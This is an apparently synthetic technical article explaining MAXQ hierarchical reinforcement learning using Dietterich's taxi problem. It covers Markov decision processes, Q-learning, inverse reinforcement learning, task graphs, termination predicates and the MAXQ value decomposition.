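# MAXQ task graphs as prior knowledge for reinforcement learning and reward inference

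## Markov decision processes, learning from reward and inferring reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards, numbers that score each step it takes. In MAXQ, a reinforcement learning method that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich developed at Oregon State University in the late 1990s, a person first splits the task into subtasks and draws up a task graph showing which subtask may call which. The program then learns how to carry out each subtask. The same graph can also be used in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where an observer tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Reinforcement learning and IRL both use the same mathematical model of sequential choice.

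### The taxi problem as a Markov decision process

That model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008; first published in a journal in 2000) defines it with five parts: a set of states $S$; a finite set of actions $A$; transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; a reward $R(s'|s,a)$ for that transition; and a distribution $P_0$ over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

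Dietterich's running example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid with four landmarks: Red, Green, Blue and Yellow. Each episode starts with the taxi on a random square and a passenger at a random landmark. The passenger's destination is also a landmark, drawn separately at random. The taxi must drive to the passenger, pick them up, drive to the destination and put them down, which ends the episode. If the passenger is already at the destination, the taxi must still pick them up and put them down. The taxi has six deterministic actions: North, South, East, West, Pickup and Putdown.

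Each action gives a reward of -1, and a successful delivery adds 20. An illegal Pickup or Putdown, such as a Pickup on a square with no passenger, gives a reward of -10. Driving into a wall leaves the taxi in place and gives the usual -1. A state consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's location (one of the four landmarks or inside the taxi) and the destination, so there are 25 x 5 x 4 = 500 states.

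The Farama Foundation's software version, *Taxi*, has slightly different rules, which matters when comparing scores. It gives the -1 reward only on steps that bring no other reward, so the final Putdown earns 20 instead of the 19 in Dietterich's version. The passenger never starts at the destination, so an episode can pass through only 400 of the 500 states. On its map, Red is in the top left corner, Green in the top right, Yellow in the bottom left, and Blue on the bottom row, one square in from the right, with a few short walls between columns.

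### Values and Q-learning

A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward an agent following $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onward. This total may be infinite if the task never ends, so a reward $t$ steps ahead is usually multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Taxi episodes end, so $\gamma$ can equal 1 there.

A taxi is on the square just below Red, and a passenger at Red wants to go to Blue. The best plan is one move, a Pickup, seven moves and a Putdown. Each of these ten actions has a reward of −1, and the delivery adds 20, so the value of the state is 10.

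The best achievable values, $V^*$, satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,[R(s'|s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')]$$

A state is worth the reward of its best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. In the example, 10 = -1 + 11. It is often handier to store a value for each action as well as each state. The Q function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards:

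$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,[R(s'|s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')]$$

For the taxi below Red, North has a Q value of 10. West has a value of 9 because the taxi hits the edge of the grid and wastes a step. South and East each take the taxi one square further from the passenger and have a value of 8. An illegal Pickup or Putdown has a value of about 0. Any policy that picks an action with the highest Q value in every state is optimal.

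Someone who knows the transition probabilities and the rewards can compute these numbers directly. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, needs neither. The program keeps a table with one entry for each state and action (500 x 6 = 3,000 for the taxi) and fills it with arbitrary starting values. Each time it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it adjusts one entry:

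$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. The table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if the program tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite.

Convergence can be slow because each update carries reward back only one step along the path. Suppose all entries start at 0 and $\alpha$ is one half. The first successful Putdown earns a reward of 19, so its entry rises to 9.5. The entry for the move just before it is -0.5, since that move has so far received only its own reward of -1. When the taxi makes that move again, the update includes some of the delivery reward and the entry rises to 4. The move before that needs yet another visit before its entry reflects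 the delivery. According to Dietterich, the length of these paths determines how long learning takes in "flat" methods, which treat the problem as one MDP with no subtasks.

### Actions that last several steps

A person planning the taxi's route would hardly think in single squares. "Drive to Blue" is a more natural unit, but it takes seven steps from Red and only five from Green. A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is an MDP that allows such actions. The transition probabilities now cover both where the action ends and the number of steps $N$ it takes, and the Bellman equation for a fixed policy becomes

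$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s',N} P(s',N|s,\pi(s))\,[R(s',N|s,\pi(s)) + \gamma^N V^\pi(s')]$$

Here $R$ is the total reward collected while the action runs. The only other change is the exponent on $\gamma$, which discounts whatever follows a long action more heavily. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a Putdown worth 19 is discounted to about 9.1 if it follows a seven-step drive. The duration drops out of the equation when $\gamma = 1$.

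### Turning the problem round

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function an agent is pursuing, given the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and some demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the agent's states and actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Rudolf Kalman had already asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from optimal control behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists came to the problem separately. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a standard econometric model of forward-looking choice and a common form of IRL are the same model described in different terms.

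Inferring an agent's reward is more useful than copying its behaviour when the surroundings change, because the reward still applies. If someone adds a wall to the taxi's grid, a memorised list of moves may fail, but an observer who knows the taxi's reward can compute a new route.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change the best policy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds the case where two quite different rewards both make the observed behaviour optimal. In the taxi task, an episode ends only with a delivery, so every route that finishes collects the delivery bonus exactly once. The quickest route is therefore still the best one if the bonus changes from 20 to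 200, or to nothing, so an observer couldn't learn the size of the bonus by watching a perfect taxi.

### Two models of an imperfect agent

Real agents make mistakes, so no sensible reward fits their behaviour if the observer assumes they always choose optimally. The two standard approaches therefore assume that an agent favours better choices but does not always make the best one. Each computes the likelihood of a candidate reward, which is the probability of the demonstrations given that reward.

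Bayesian IRL dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the agent's actions as evidence about its reward. In the notation of Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent's choices follow

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))$$

An agent that behaves this way is Boltzmann-rational. With $\beta = 0$ it picks actions at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect play. If the taxi is again below Red and $\beta = 1$, it drives North about 61% of the time, bumps into the edge 22% of the time, and goes South or East 8% of the time each, while each illegal action has a chance below 1 in 30,000. With $\beta = 5$, it drives North more than 99% of the time. Cundy and Filan also use a variant whose Q values allow for the agent's own future mistakes, whereas $Q^*$ assumes perfect play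 after the current step.

Multiplying these probabilities along a demonstration gives the likelihood of the whole record. Bayes' theorem then combines it with a prior, a probability for each reward function before any evidence:

$$P(R\,|\,\text{demonstrations}) \propto P(\text{demonstrations}\,|\,R)\,P(R)$$

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers a probability distribution over reward functions, which suits a problem that rarely has a single solution. The prior can also encode what a person already knows. For tasks with a goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior under which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones.

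Maximum entropy IRL assigns probabilities to whole paths. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by a list of features and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the average feature counts in the demonstrations. They choose the one with the greatest entropy, the one that adds no further preference among paths. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path $\zeta$ is then

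$$P(\zeta) \propto \exp(\text{total reward of } \zeta)$$

For actions with uncertain outcomes they use an approximation that also multiplies in the transition probabilities.

The two models can disagree even about an agent with no preference between routes. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model splits the probability at each junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. They then compared the models on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The maximum entropy model's predicted route matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route, by distance, on 53.0% of held-out trips, compared with 50.4% for the Boltzmann model. The gain was statistically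 significant but small, and Bayesian IRL has remained widely used.

An imperfect agent's behaviour reveals more about its reward than a perfect agent's does. How often the taxi chooses North over West depends on the difference between their Q values, so an observer who knows $\beta$ can calculate that difference. But some ambiguity remains however long the observer watches, as Cao and colleagues show for a close relative of the Boltzmann agent that earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves one undetermined for every state. The taxi's reward function has 3,000 numbers and its choice probabilities supply 2,500, so behaviour alone cannot determine the other 500. The observer still cannot determine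 the delivery bonus, because raising it adds the same amount to all six Q values in every state and so does not change how a Boltzmann-rational taxi drives.

### The price of testing a reward

To score a candidate reward, the observer needs its Q values, which means solving a new MDP for each candidate. In Cundy and Filan's version of the taxi problem, the observer doesn't know which squares, up to five of them, are free to enter. Even this modest uncertainty allows about 6.7 million reward functions, each with its own 500-state problem to solve. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the computation by moving through the space of rewards in small steps and updating the old policy whenever it stops being optimal. Even so, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that standard Bayesian IRL may have to solve the planning problem thousands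 of times.

IRL normally requires repeated solving, but some methods avoid it. Bajgar and colleagues propose Q values first and then compute the reward from them, which takes little more than a subtraction for each state and action if the transition probabilities are available. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) eliminate repeated solving altogether. They train a model to imitate the demonstrations, extract from it the slope of the Q function with respect to the action, and use that to recover the values and then the reward. On maze and simulated robot tasks, their method usually trained two to three times faster than the fastest alternative.

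None of these learning or inference methods uses the division of a task into parts, which a person can easily see in the taxi problem. The taxi fetches a passenger and then delivers them, and driving to a landmark is the same skill both times. Dietterich proposes that a person write down this structure so that the learner has fewer policies to search, and accepts that the best policy may be excluded. An observer inferring reward faces a different problem, because the observed agent may not divide its task the way the observer does. The question is what a person's knowledge of a task's parts adds to learning from reward and to inferring reward from behaviour.

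## Task graphs, subtasks and termination predicates

For each subtask in a MAXQ task graph, the designer decides when it ends, what it may do, and how desirable each possible ending is. The program learns the rest from reward.

### The parts of a subtask

Dietterich defines a subtask $M_i$ as a triple, $\langle T_i, A_i, \tilde{R}_i \rangle$:

- $T_i$ is the termination predicate, a test on the state. It divides the states into active ones, where the program may run the subtask, and terminal ones, where the subtask is over. The subtask ends as soon as the state becomes terminal, even if one of its children is still running.
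- $A_i$ is the set of children the subtask may call. A child is either a primitive action, such as North, or another subtask. The set can differ from state to state.
- $\tilde{R}_i(s')$ is the pseudo-reward, a number attached to each terminal state $s'$ to show how good an ending it is. It is zero in every active state, and the program uses it only while learning.

A primitive action counts as a subtask. The program can call it in any state, it ends after one step, and its pseudo-reward is always zero. The root subtask $M_0$ is the whole task.

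Choosing a pseudo-reward for every terminal state would be laborious, so in his experiments Dietterich gave each subtask a goal predicate, a second test that identifies which terminal states count as success. Those states get a pseudo-reward of 0, and all other terminal states get the same penalty, such as -100. In a maze of hallways, the subtask of going east along a hallway ends when the robot reaches the next intersection or leaves the hallway the wrong way, but only reaching the intersection satisfies the goal predicate. The penalty has to be large enough that success is always the better choice. With a reward of -1 per step, a penalty of 100 makes it worth taking up to 99 extra steps to reach a goal state.

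Subtasks can have parameters. Driving to Red and driving to Blue differ only in the target, so Dietterich writes them as a single subtask, Navigate(t), where t is a landmark. Each value of t still defines a separate subtask with its own termination predicate and policy, so four landmarks make four subtasks. If t could be any of the grid's 25 squares, there would be 25 subtasks to learn, and a parent task free to choose t would have 25 candidates to try.

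A task graph has an arrow from each subtask to each of its children. The graph must not contain a cycle, so no subtask may call itself, either directly or through its descendants. Jonsson and Gómez (2016) explain in *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* that this rule avoids infinite recursion. If Root could call Get and Get could call Root, the program might keep making calls forever without moving the taxi.

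### The taxi's task graph

Dietterich divides the taxi problem into four subtasks:

| Subtask | Children | Over when |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Get, Put | the taxi has delivered the passenger |
| Get | Navigate(source), Pickup | the passenger is in the taxi |
| Put | Navigate(destination), Putdown | the passenger is not in the taxi |
| Navigate(t) | North, South, East, West | the taxi is at t |

The arrow from Get to Navigate is labeled "t = source", which sets the target to where the passenger is waiting. The arrow from Put sets it to the destination. Both arrows lead to the same node, so Get and Put share whatever the program learns about driving.

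Dietterich's *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* treats Put as terminated whenever the passenger is not in the taxi. This includes states where the passenger is still waiting, because there is nobody to deliver yet and so there is no reason to call Put. Since Putdown is legal only at the destination, a passenger who leaves the taxi has always arrived.

Dietterich describes Root's goal as the passenger being at their destination, but a quarter of episodes begin that way because he draws the passenger's starting landmark and destination independently. A termination predicate that tested only this condition would end those episodes before the taxi moved. None of the 500 states records whether the taxi has already carried the passenger, so the model needs an extra "finished" state for Root to test. Dietterich's general definition of an episodic MDP does include such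 a state.

### Running a hierarchical policy

A hierarchical policy is a set of policies, one for each subtask. Given a state, a subtask's policy selects a child to call, either a primitive action or another subtask. The program runs these policies like subroutines, keeping a stack of the subtasks in progress, with Root at the bottom and the most recent call on top.

At each step the program uses the policy of the subtask on top of the stack to choose a child, then adds that child to the stack. It repeats this until it reaches a primitive action, which it removes from the stack and carries out. Then it tests every subtask on the stack against the new state. If any have terminated, it removes the one closest to Root, along with everything above it. Control returns to the subtask that called it, which is now on top of the stack.

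Take the earlier example, in which the taxi is on the square just below Red and a passenger at Red wants to go to Blue. Root calls Get, Get calls Navigate(Red) and Navigate(Red) calls North. The whole episode runs as follows:

| Primitive action | Subtasks on the stack | Over afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| North | Root, Get, Navigate(Red) | Navigate(Red) |
| Pickup | Root, Get | Get |
| South twice, East three times, South twice | Root, Put, Navigate(Blue) | Navigate(Blue), after the last move |
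| Putdown | Root, Put | Put and Root |

The final Putdown ends two subtasks at once. Root is the one lower in the stack, so the program removes both and stops.

Testing every subtask on the stack for termination matters when actions can go wrong. For example, a robot following a wall might slip out of the hallway, which ends the larger subtask of going down that hallway. The program then stops the wall-following too, because it no longer has a purpose. In Dietterich's earlier preprint, the program removed finished subtasks only from the top of the stack, so a child could have continued after its parent had ended.

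The stack also means that the state alone may not determine what the agent does. Suppose that the passenger is waiting at Red, that Get could call Navigate with any landmark, and that Get's half-learned policy picks Green from the bottom row of the grid and Red from the middle row. A taxi that starts on the bottom row will still be heading for Green when it reaches the middle row, because Navigate(Green) is on its stack. A taxi that starts on that same middle-row square will head for Red. The two taxis act differently in the same state, so the policy is not Markovian in the original state. It becomes Markovian if the state includes the contents of the stack.

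An observer who records only states and actions does not see the stack of active subtasks. If the taxi is well trained, the observer can infer the stack from the state. For example, if the passenger is waiting and the taxi is somewhere else, the taxi must be partway through Get and Navigate(source). In other tasks, the state may not determine the stack.

### What the graph asserts and what it leaves to learning

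A task graph bars the agent from taking some actions during some subtasks. A taxi can only move during Navigate, and it cannot attempt a Putdown during Get. This prevents many useless attempts. A flat learner that picks actions at random tries Pickup or Putdown on a third of its steps, and nearly all of these attempts are illegal and incur a penalty of 10.

The graph also forces the agent through certain states. Once Get has called Navigate(Red), the taxi has to reach Red before Get can choose again. More generally, a parent can act only by passing through the terminal states of its children. This does no harm in the taxi problem, since every successful trip goes through the passenger's landmark and then the destination, but in other problems it can rule out the best route. Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* describes an earlier method that learns to reach a goal more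 efficiently by dividing up the state space, though the resulting paths are slightly worse. When Dietterich writes that method as a task graph, the robot travels from landmark to landmark and cannot take a more direct route that misses them.

The arrows do not specify an order, so a parent may call its children in any sequence and may call the same child many times. The termination predicates ensure that the taxi fetches the passenger before delivering them. Put is terminated whenever the passenger is outside the taxi, and Get is terminated once the passenger is inside. Root can therefore call exactly one child in every state, which leaves nothing to learn at that level.

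Get has slightly more to learn. When the taxi is away from the passenger, Get must learn that calling Navigate is better than attempting a Pickup. When the taxi arrives, Navigate(source) has terminated and Pickup is the only child left. Put works the same way. Most of the learning therefore happens in Navigate, which has to find its way to each of the four landmarks around walls whose locations the graph's designer did not need to know.

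In this example, the termination predicates encode at least as much of the prior knowledge as the arrows do. They are therefore valuable, but a badly chosen one can do a lot of damage.

### How a natural predicate can trap the agent

Dietterich found it easy to make mistakes when writing termination predicates, and gives an example with two adjacent rooms connected by two doors. A robot starts in the left-hand room and has to reach a goal in the right-hand room, with a reward of −1 for each move. Root has two children, Exit and GotoGoal. Exit ends when the robot has left the left-hand room, and GotoGoal ends when the robot reaches the goal. At first the robot can move only north, south and east, so it cannot go back, and the graph works.

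Now suppose that the robot can also move west, and that the designer ends GotoGoal when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room, counting both as success. This is a natural choice, since Exit also ends when the robot leaves its room. GotoGoal then has three acceptable endings (the goal and the two doors), and its best policy is to head for the nearest. A robot that has just come in by the upper door is two moves from the goal, and one that has just come in by the lower door is six moves from it. In both cases the robot is only one move from the room it left, so the shortest way to finish GotoGoal is to step straight back out.

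Root then calls Exit, the robot walks into the right-hand room again, and GotoGoal sends it back. This repeats forever unless the robot happens to be very close to the goal when a call to GotoGoal starts. Root can't learn to avoid the loop because Exit and GotoGoal are the only subtasks it can call. The rule against cycles doesn't help either, because it only prevents endless calls within the stack, and here every call finishes.

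A simple fix is to let leaving the room still end GotoGoal, but have only reaching the goal satisfy the goal predicate. Stepping back through the door then incurs the penalty, so the robot walks to the goal instead. Dietterich warns that such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complicated tasks.

He came across a similar trap in a larger maze designed by the computer scientist Ronald Parr, which consists of hallways joined by intersections. The ExitHall subtask takes the robot along a hallway until it enters an intersection. The subtask's designer has to specify that this is a different intersection from the one the robot came from. Otherwise the robot learns to take one step backwards, which is a much easier way to enter an intersection.

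Both mistakes occur because each subtask learns to reach whichever of its accepted end states gives it the most reward, regardless of the parent task's goal. This can lose some reward even when the predicates are correct. A person asked to "leave the hallway" can be relied on to understand why, but a termination predicate has to include the reason.

### Why a subtask cannot mean "take five steps"

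A termination predicate is a test on the current state, and the taxi's state does not include elapsed time. A taxi that has made five moves may be in the same state as one that has made two. The predicate would give the same result for both, so no subtask can be defined to end after five steps regardless of what those steps achieve.

One solution is to add a counter to the state. A counter from 0 to 5 has six values, so it would turn the taxi's 500 states into 3,000. Another is to end the subtask when it reaches a result rather than after a set number of attempts, as Dietterich did in Parr's maze. In the original design, a robot that meets an obstacle can try to take one step back and then five to the side, and it stops after those six attempts even if some slip or hit walls. Dietterich's version, Back, requires the robot to move at least one square back and at least three to the side, unless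 a wall gets in the way.

Back needs some memory, since the robot can't tell how far it has moved without knowing where it began. Dietterich supplies the starting position as a parameter. This works, but each combination of parameter values defines a separate subtask, so Back becomes a different subtask for each of the maze's thousands of starting squares. His whole graph for the maze stored 52,043 values, compared with the 4,300 that Parr reports for the original design.

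### Other ways to write down a hierarchy

Dietterich credits earlier work by Satinder Singh (1992), Leslie Kaelbling (1993), Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton (1993), and Thomas Dean and Shieau-Hong Lin (1995) with defining subtasks by the conditions that end them. Singh's method required each subtask to have a single terminal state. Dayan and Hinton gave each subgoal a fixed value. Dean and Lin started with guesses about how good each ending was and had the program revise them. MAXQ combines these ideas in one general framework, but there were other ways to give a program the structure of a task.

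The oldest related formalism is the hierarchical task network, which comes from planning. This kind of planner writes out a complete plan using a library that describes how to break each high-level activity into lower-level ones. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, report that such planners can produce plans with tens of thousands of steps, while flat planners manage only tens. The library is prior knowledge much like a task graph, although it usually specifies the order of the steps and may allow an activity to contain a smaller version of itself, which a task graph forbids. The main difference is that a classical planner works from a description of what each action does, while a MAXQ program learns by trial and error which child to call, in environments where actions may have uncertain results.

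Options are closer to MAXQ. An option is a multi-step action with a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow and a rule for stopping. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced options in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* as an extension of the ordinary notion of an action. A MAXQ subtask with a learned policy is an option that stops with probability 0 in every active state and probability 1 in every terminal state. Options in general can stop with any probability. As the tutorial *Temporal Abstraction* explains, their policies and stopping rules can also depend on history, so an option can stop after a fixed number of steps, such as five.

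A task graph restricts the agent's choices, whereas options can add to them if the designer keeps all the primitive actions available. Dietterich notes that the agent can then still find the best possible policy, but that the options may slow its learning.

His description of where options come from is now out of date. He assumes that a programmer writes an option's policy in full or that a separate process learns it beforehand, and he counts this as a disadvantage because complete policies are hard to write. This account was already incomplete in 1999, when Sutton and colleagues showed how a program could learn about an option from fragments of its execution and use subgoals to improve the option itself. Researchers then looked for ways to find subgoals automatically. Some methods pick out states that the agent visits often on successful attempts but rarely on failed ones. Others look for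 bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms, and train an option to reach each one. In 2017 Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup introduced option-critic, a method that needs no subgoals. It adjusts the options' policies and stopping rules together to increase the reward on the whole task, and the designer chooses only the number of options. The practical difference today is that the designer of a task graph specifies what each part of the task is for, while a learned option may not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a part.

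Parr and Stuart Russell's own approach, the hierarchy of abstract machines (HAM), is closer to an unfinished computer program. Each machine has four kinds of state. An action state carries out an action, a call state runs another machine, a stop state hands control back, and a choice state leaves the next move open. The agent learns only what to do in the choice states. A very simple machine might repeatedly choose between right and down, which rules out every policy that ever goes up or left. A designer can leave almost everything open or specify nearly the whole solution.

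Parr and Russell wrote machines on three levels for Parr's maze. The top machine chooses a direction at each intersection. A second-level machine moves the robot along the hallway and, at each obstacle, chooses among four strategies, two that back away and two that follow the wall. The lowest machines carry out those strategies one move at a time.

A HAM can express things that a task graph cannot, because a machine keeps track of its place in its own program. For example, it can count to five, or switch between walking forwards and feeling its way along a wall, whereas Dietterich had to turn those two modes into separate subtasks with separate termination predicates. A HAM also doesn't need a goal for each part. Parr and Russell object that subgoals can require a lot of outside knowledge, and that their value can be hard to relate to the value of the whole task. The traps in the two-room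 maze and ExitHall support this objection. A HAM would avoid the ExitHall trap because its choices are evaluated by their effect on the whole task, and stepping back to the previous intersection brings the robot no closer to the end of the maze.

But judging every choice by its effect on the whole task makes learned behavior harder to reuse. In a HAM, a machine with two callers counts as two machines. A HAM for the taxi problem would contain one copy of the drive to Red for fetching passengers and another for delivering them, and the program would have to learn each separately. A task graph has a single Navigate(Red), so what the program learns about driving to Red while fetching passengers also applies when it delivers them.

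## How MAXQ splits a value function and learns the parts

Get and Put can share one Navigate(Red) only if the program keeps the reward from driving to Red separate from the value of what the taxi does next. MAXQ therefore splits the value of a state into one term for each subtask on the stack and one for the primitive action at the top. The program learns the terms separately and adds them when it needs the total.

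### A child's value as its parent's reward

A fixed hierarchical policy $\pi$ gives every subtask a rule for choosing its children. Dietterich defines the projected value function $V^\pi(i,s)$ as the total reward the agent can expect under $\pi$ from state $s$ until subtask $i$ ends. It includes reward earned while $i$'s descendants run, but not reward earned after control returns to the caller. For the root, subtask 0, it is the value of the whole task.

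Suppose that subtask $i$ calls child $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and that the child runs for $N$ steps. The rewards fall into two groups:

$$V^\pi(i,s) = E\big[(r_t + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} r_{t+N-1}) + (\gamma^N r_{t+N} + \gamma^{N+1} r_{t+N+1} + \dots)\big]$$

The first group is what the agent collects while the child runs, which is $V^\pi(a,s)$ by definition. The second is what it collects between the end of the child and the end of $i$. If the child ends in state $s'$, that second part is worth $V^\pi(i,s')$, discounted for the $N$ steps that have passed. With $a = \pi_i(s)$, averaging over where the child might end and how many steps it might take gives

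$$V^\pi(i,s) = V^\pi(a,s) + E\big[\gamma^N\, V^\pi(i,s')\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation of an SMDP. Its states are the active states of $i$, its actions are the children of $i$, and the reward for calling child $a$ is the child's own value, $V^\pi(a,s)$. In the SMDP for Get, driving to Red is a single action with one reward, whether it takes one move or eight. This requires the children's policies to be fixed, because otherwise the probabilities of where and when a child ends would keep changing.

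The derivation also assumes that the child subtask runs until its own termination condition is met. If a robot slips out of a hallway while following a wall, the larger subtask ends first, but the wall-following subtask's value still counts rewards that would have come later. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) derive a more general equation, for hierarchies of any depth, that separates the end of a subtask from the moment when the agent may choose again.

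The second term of the Bellman equation is the completion function. It is the expected reward for finishing subtask $i$ after child $a$ has ended, discounted back to the moment when the child began:

$$C^\pi(i,s,a) = E\big[\gamma^N\, V^\pi(i,s')\big]$$

If the child's last step also ends the parent, nothing remains to complete and $V^\pi(i,s')$ is 0. The Q value of calling child $a$ is then the sum of two parts:

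$$Q^\pi(i,s,a) = V^\pi(a,s) + C^\pi(i,s,a)$$

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes this recursive split as the key insight of MAXQ. It is recursive because the child's value has the same form. If $a$ is a subtask, $V^\pi(a,s)$ equals $Q^\pi(a,s,\pi_a(s))$, which splits again into the value of a grandchild and another completion term. If $a$ is a primitive action, $V^\pi(a,s)$ is just its expected one-step reward and the recursion stops. Suppose that Root's policy picks $a_1$, the policy of $a_1$ picks $a_2$, and so on down to the primitive action $a_m$. With $a_0$ standing for Root, the value of the whole task is

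$$V^\pi(0,s) = V^\pi(a_m,s) + \sum_{k=1}^{m} C^\pi(a_{k-1},s,a_k)$$

Every term refers to the same state $s$, the agent's current state. The program needs to store only the completion values for the subtasks and the one-step values for the primitive actions, and it computes the rest.

Dietterich's representation theorem shows that for any hierarchical policy that fits the task graph, good or bad, some set of stored values makes the sum equal to the policy's true expected reward. The proof applies the SMDP result at each level of the graph, from the bottom up. The theorem assumes that the program keeps a separate entry for every state, and it does not establish whether a program can find the right values by trial and error.

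### The taxi's value of 10, term by term

Dietterich illustrates the sum with the situation from earlier sections. In this state, $s_1$, the taxi is one square below Red, where a passenger is waiting to go to Blue. The policy is optimal and there is no discounting.

| Term | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $V(\text{North}, s_1)$ | −1 | the reward for the move itself |
| $C(\text{Navigate(Red)}, s_1, \text{North})$ | 0 | the move ends the drive, so none of the drive remains |
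| $C(\text{Get}, s_1, \text{Navigate(Red)})$ | −1 | the Pickup that follows the drive |
| $C(\text{Root}, s_1, \text{Get})$ | 12 | seven moves and a Putdown at −1 each, plus 20 for the delivery |

The total is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10, the same value that a flat calculation gives. The first two terms add up to −1, the value of Navigate(Red). Adding the third gives −2, the value of Get, and adding the fourth gives 10, the value of Root.

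The 12 in the last row is the value of the state after Get, so it splits in the same way. The taxi is now at Red with the passenger on board, and Root calls Put, which calls Navigate(Blue), which calls South. The reward is −1 for this move, −6 in total for the other six moves of the drive, and 19 for the Putdown. Root has nothing left to do after Put, so the value is −1 − 6 + 19 + 0 = 12.

The same method works with discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the delivery trip is worth about 3.9 when it begins, two steps after $s_1$, so $C(\text{Root}, s_1, \text{Get})$ is about 3.1. The Pickup is one step away and counts as −0.9. The sum is −1 + 0 − 0.9 + 3.1, or about 1.2.

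The split lets Get and Put share the value of the drive to Red. If the taxi is on the same square but the passenger is already on board, with Red as the destination, the drive is still worth −1. Only the completion term differs, because a Putdown worth 19 follows the drive instead of a Pickup worth −1. In *The MAXQ Method for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Dietterich represents this distinction in a diagram called the MAXQ graph, which has two kinds of node. A Max node stands for a subtask or a primitive action, and its value is the same whichever parent calls it. A Q node stands for one parent's use of one child and holds the completion value, which depends on the parent. Navigate has a single Max node, with one Q node above it for Get and another for Put.

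### MAXQ-0

Dietterich presents the learning algorithm in two stages. The simpler one, MAXQ-0, works only when all pseudo-rewards are zero. To run subtask $i$ from state $s$, the program follows these steps:

1. If $i$ is a primitive action, carry it out, receive reward $r$, move the stored value towards it with $V(i,s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V(i,s) + \alpha r$, and return the number 1, for one step taken.
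2. Otherwise, set a step counter to 0 and repeat steps 3 to 6 until $i$ has terminated.
3. Choose a child $a$ according to an exploration policy, a rule that sometimes tries children that do not currently look best.
4. Run MAXQ-0 on $a$ from $s$. The call returns $N$, the number of primitive actions it took.
5. Observe the new state $s'$ and update the completion value: $C(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)C(i,s,a) + \alpha\,\gamma^N V(i,s')$.
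6. Add $N$ to the counter and continue from $s'$.
7. When $i$ has terminated, return the counter to the caller.

Step 5 resembles a Q-learning update without the immediate reward. It omits the reward that the child collected because the child's value already includes it.

The program does not store $V(i,s')$ for a subtask, so it computes the value each time by searching down the graph. At each subtask it takes the child with the highest $V(a,s') + C(i,s',a)$, and it finds each child's value in the same way. From $s_1$, the taxi's graph has only five paths from Root to a primitive action. Four go through Get and Navigate(Red) to the moves, and one goes through Get to Pickup. In larger graphs the search can take a lot of computation. Dietterich suggests skipping branches that cannot lead to the highest value, or recomputing only the values that have changed since the last step.

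The listing also leaves out what happens when an ancestor terminates and interrupts a subtask. The program then skips the completion updates for the interrupted subtasks, since none of them ran to the end. However, if a child has met its own termination condition, its parent can still update the entry for that child, even though the parent has also ended. This happens at the end of every taxi episode, when the Putdown finishes both Put and Root.

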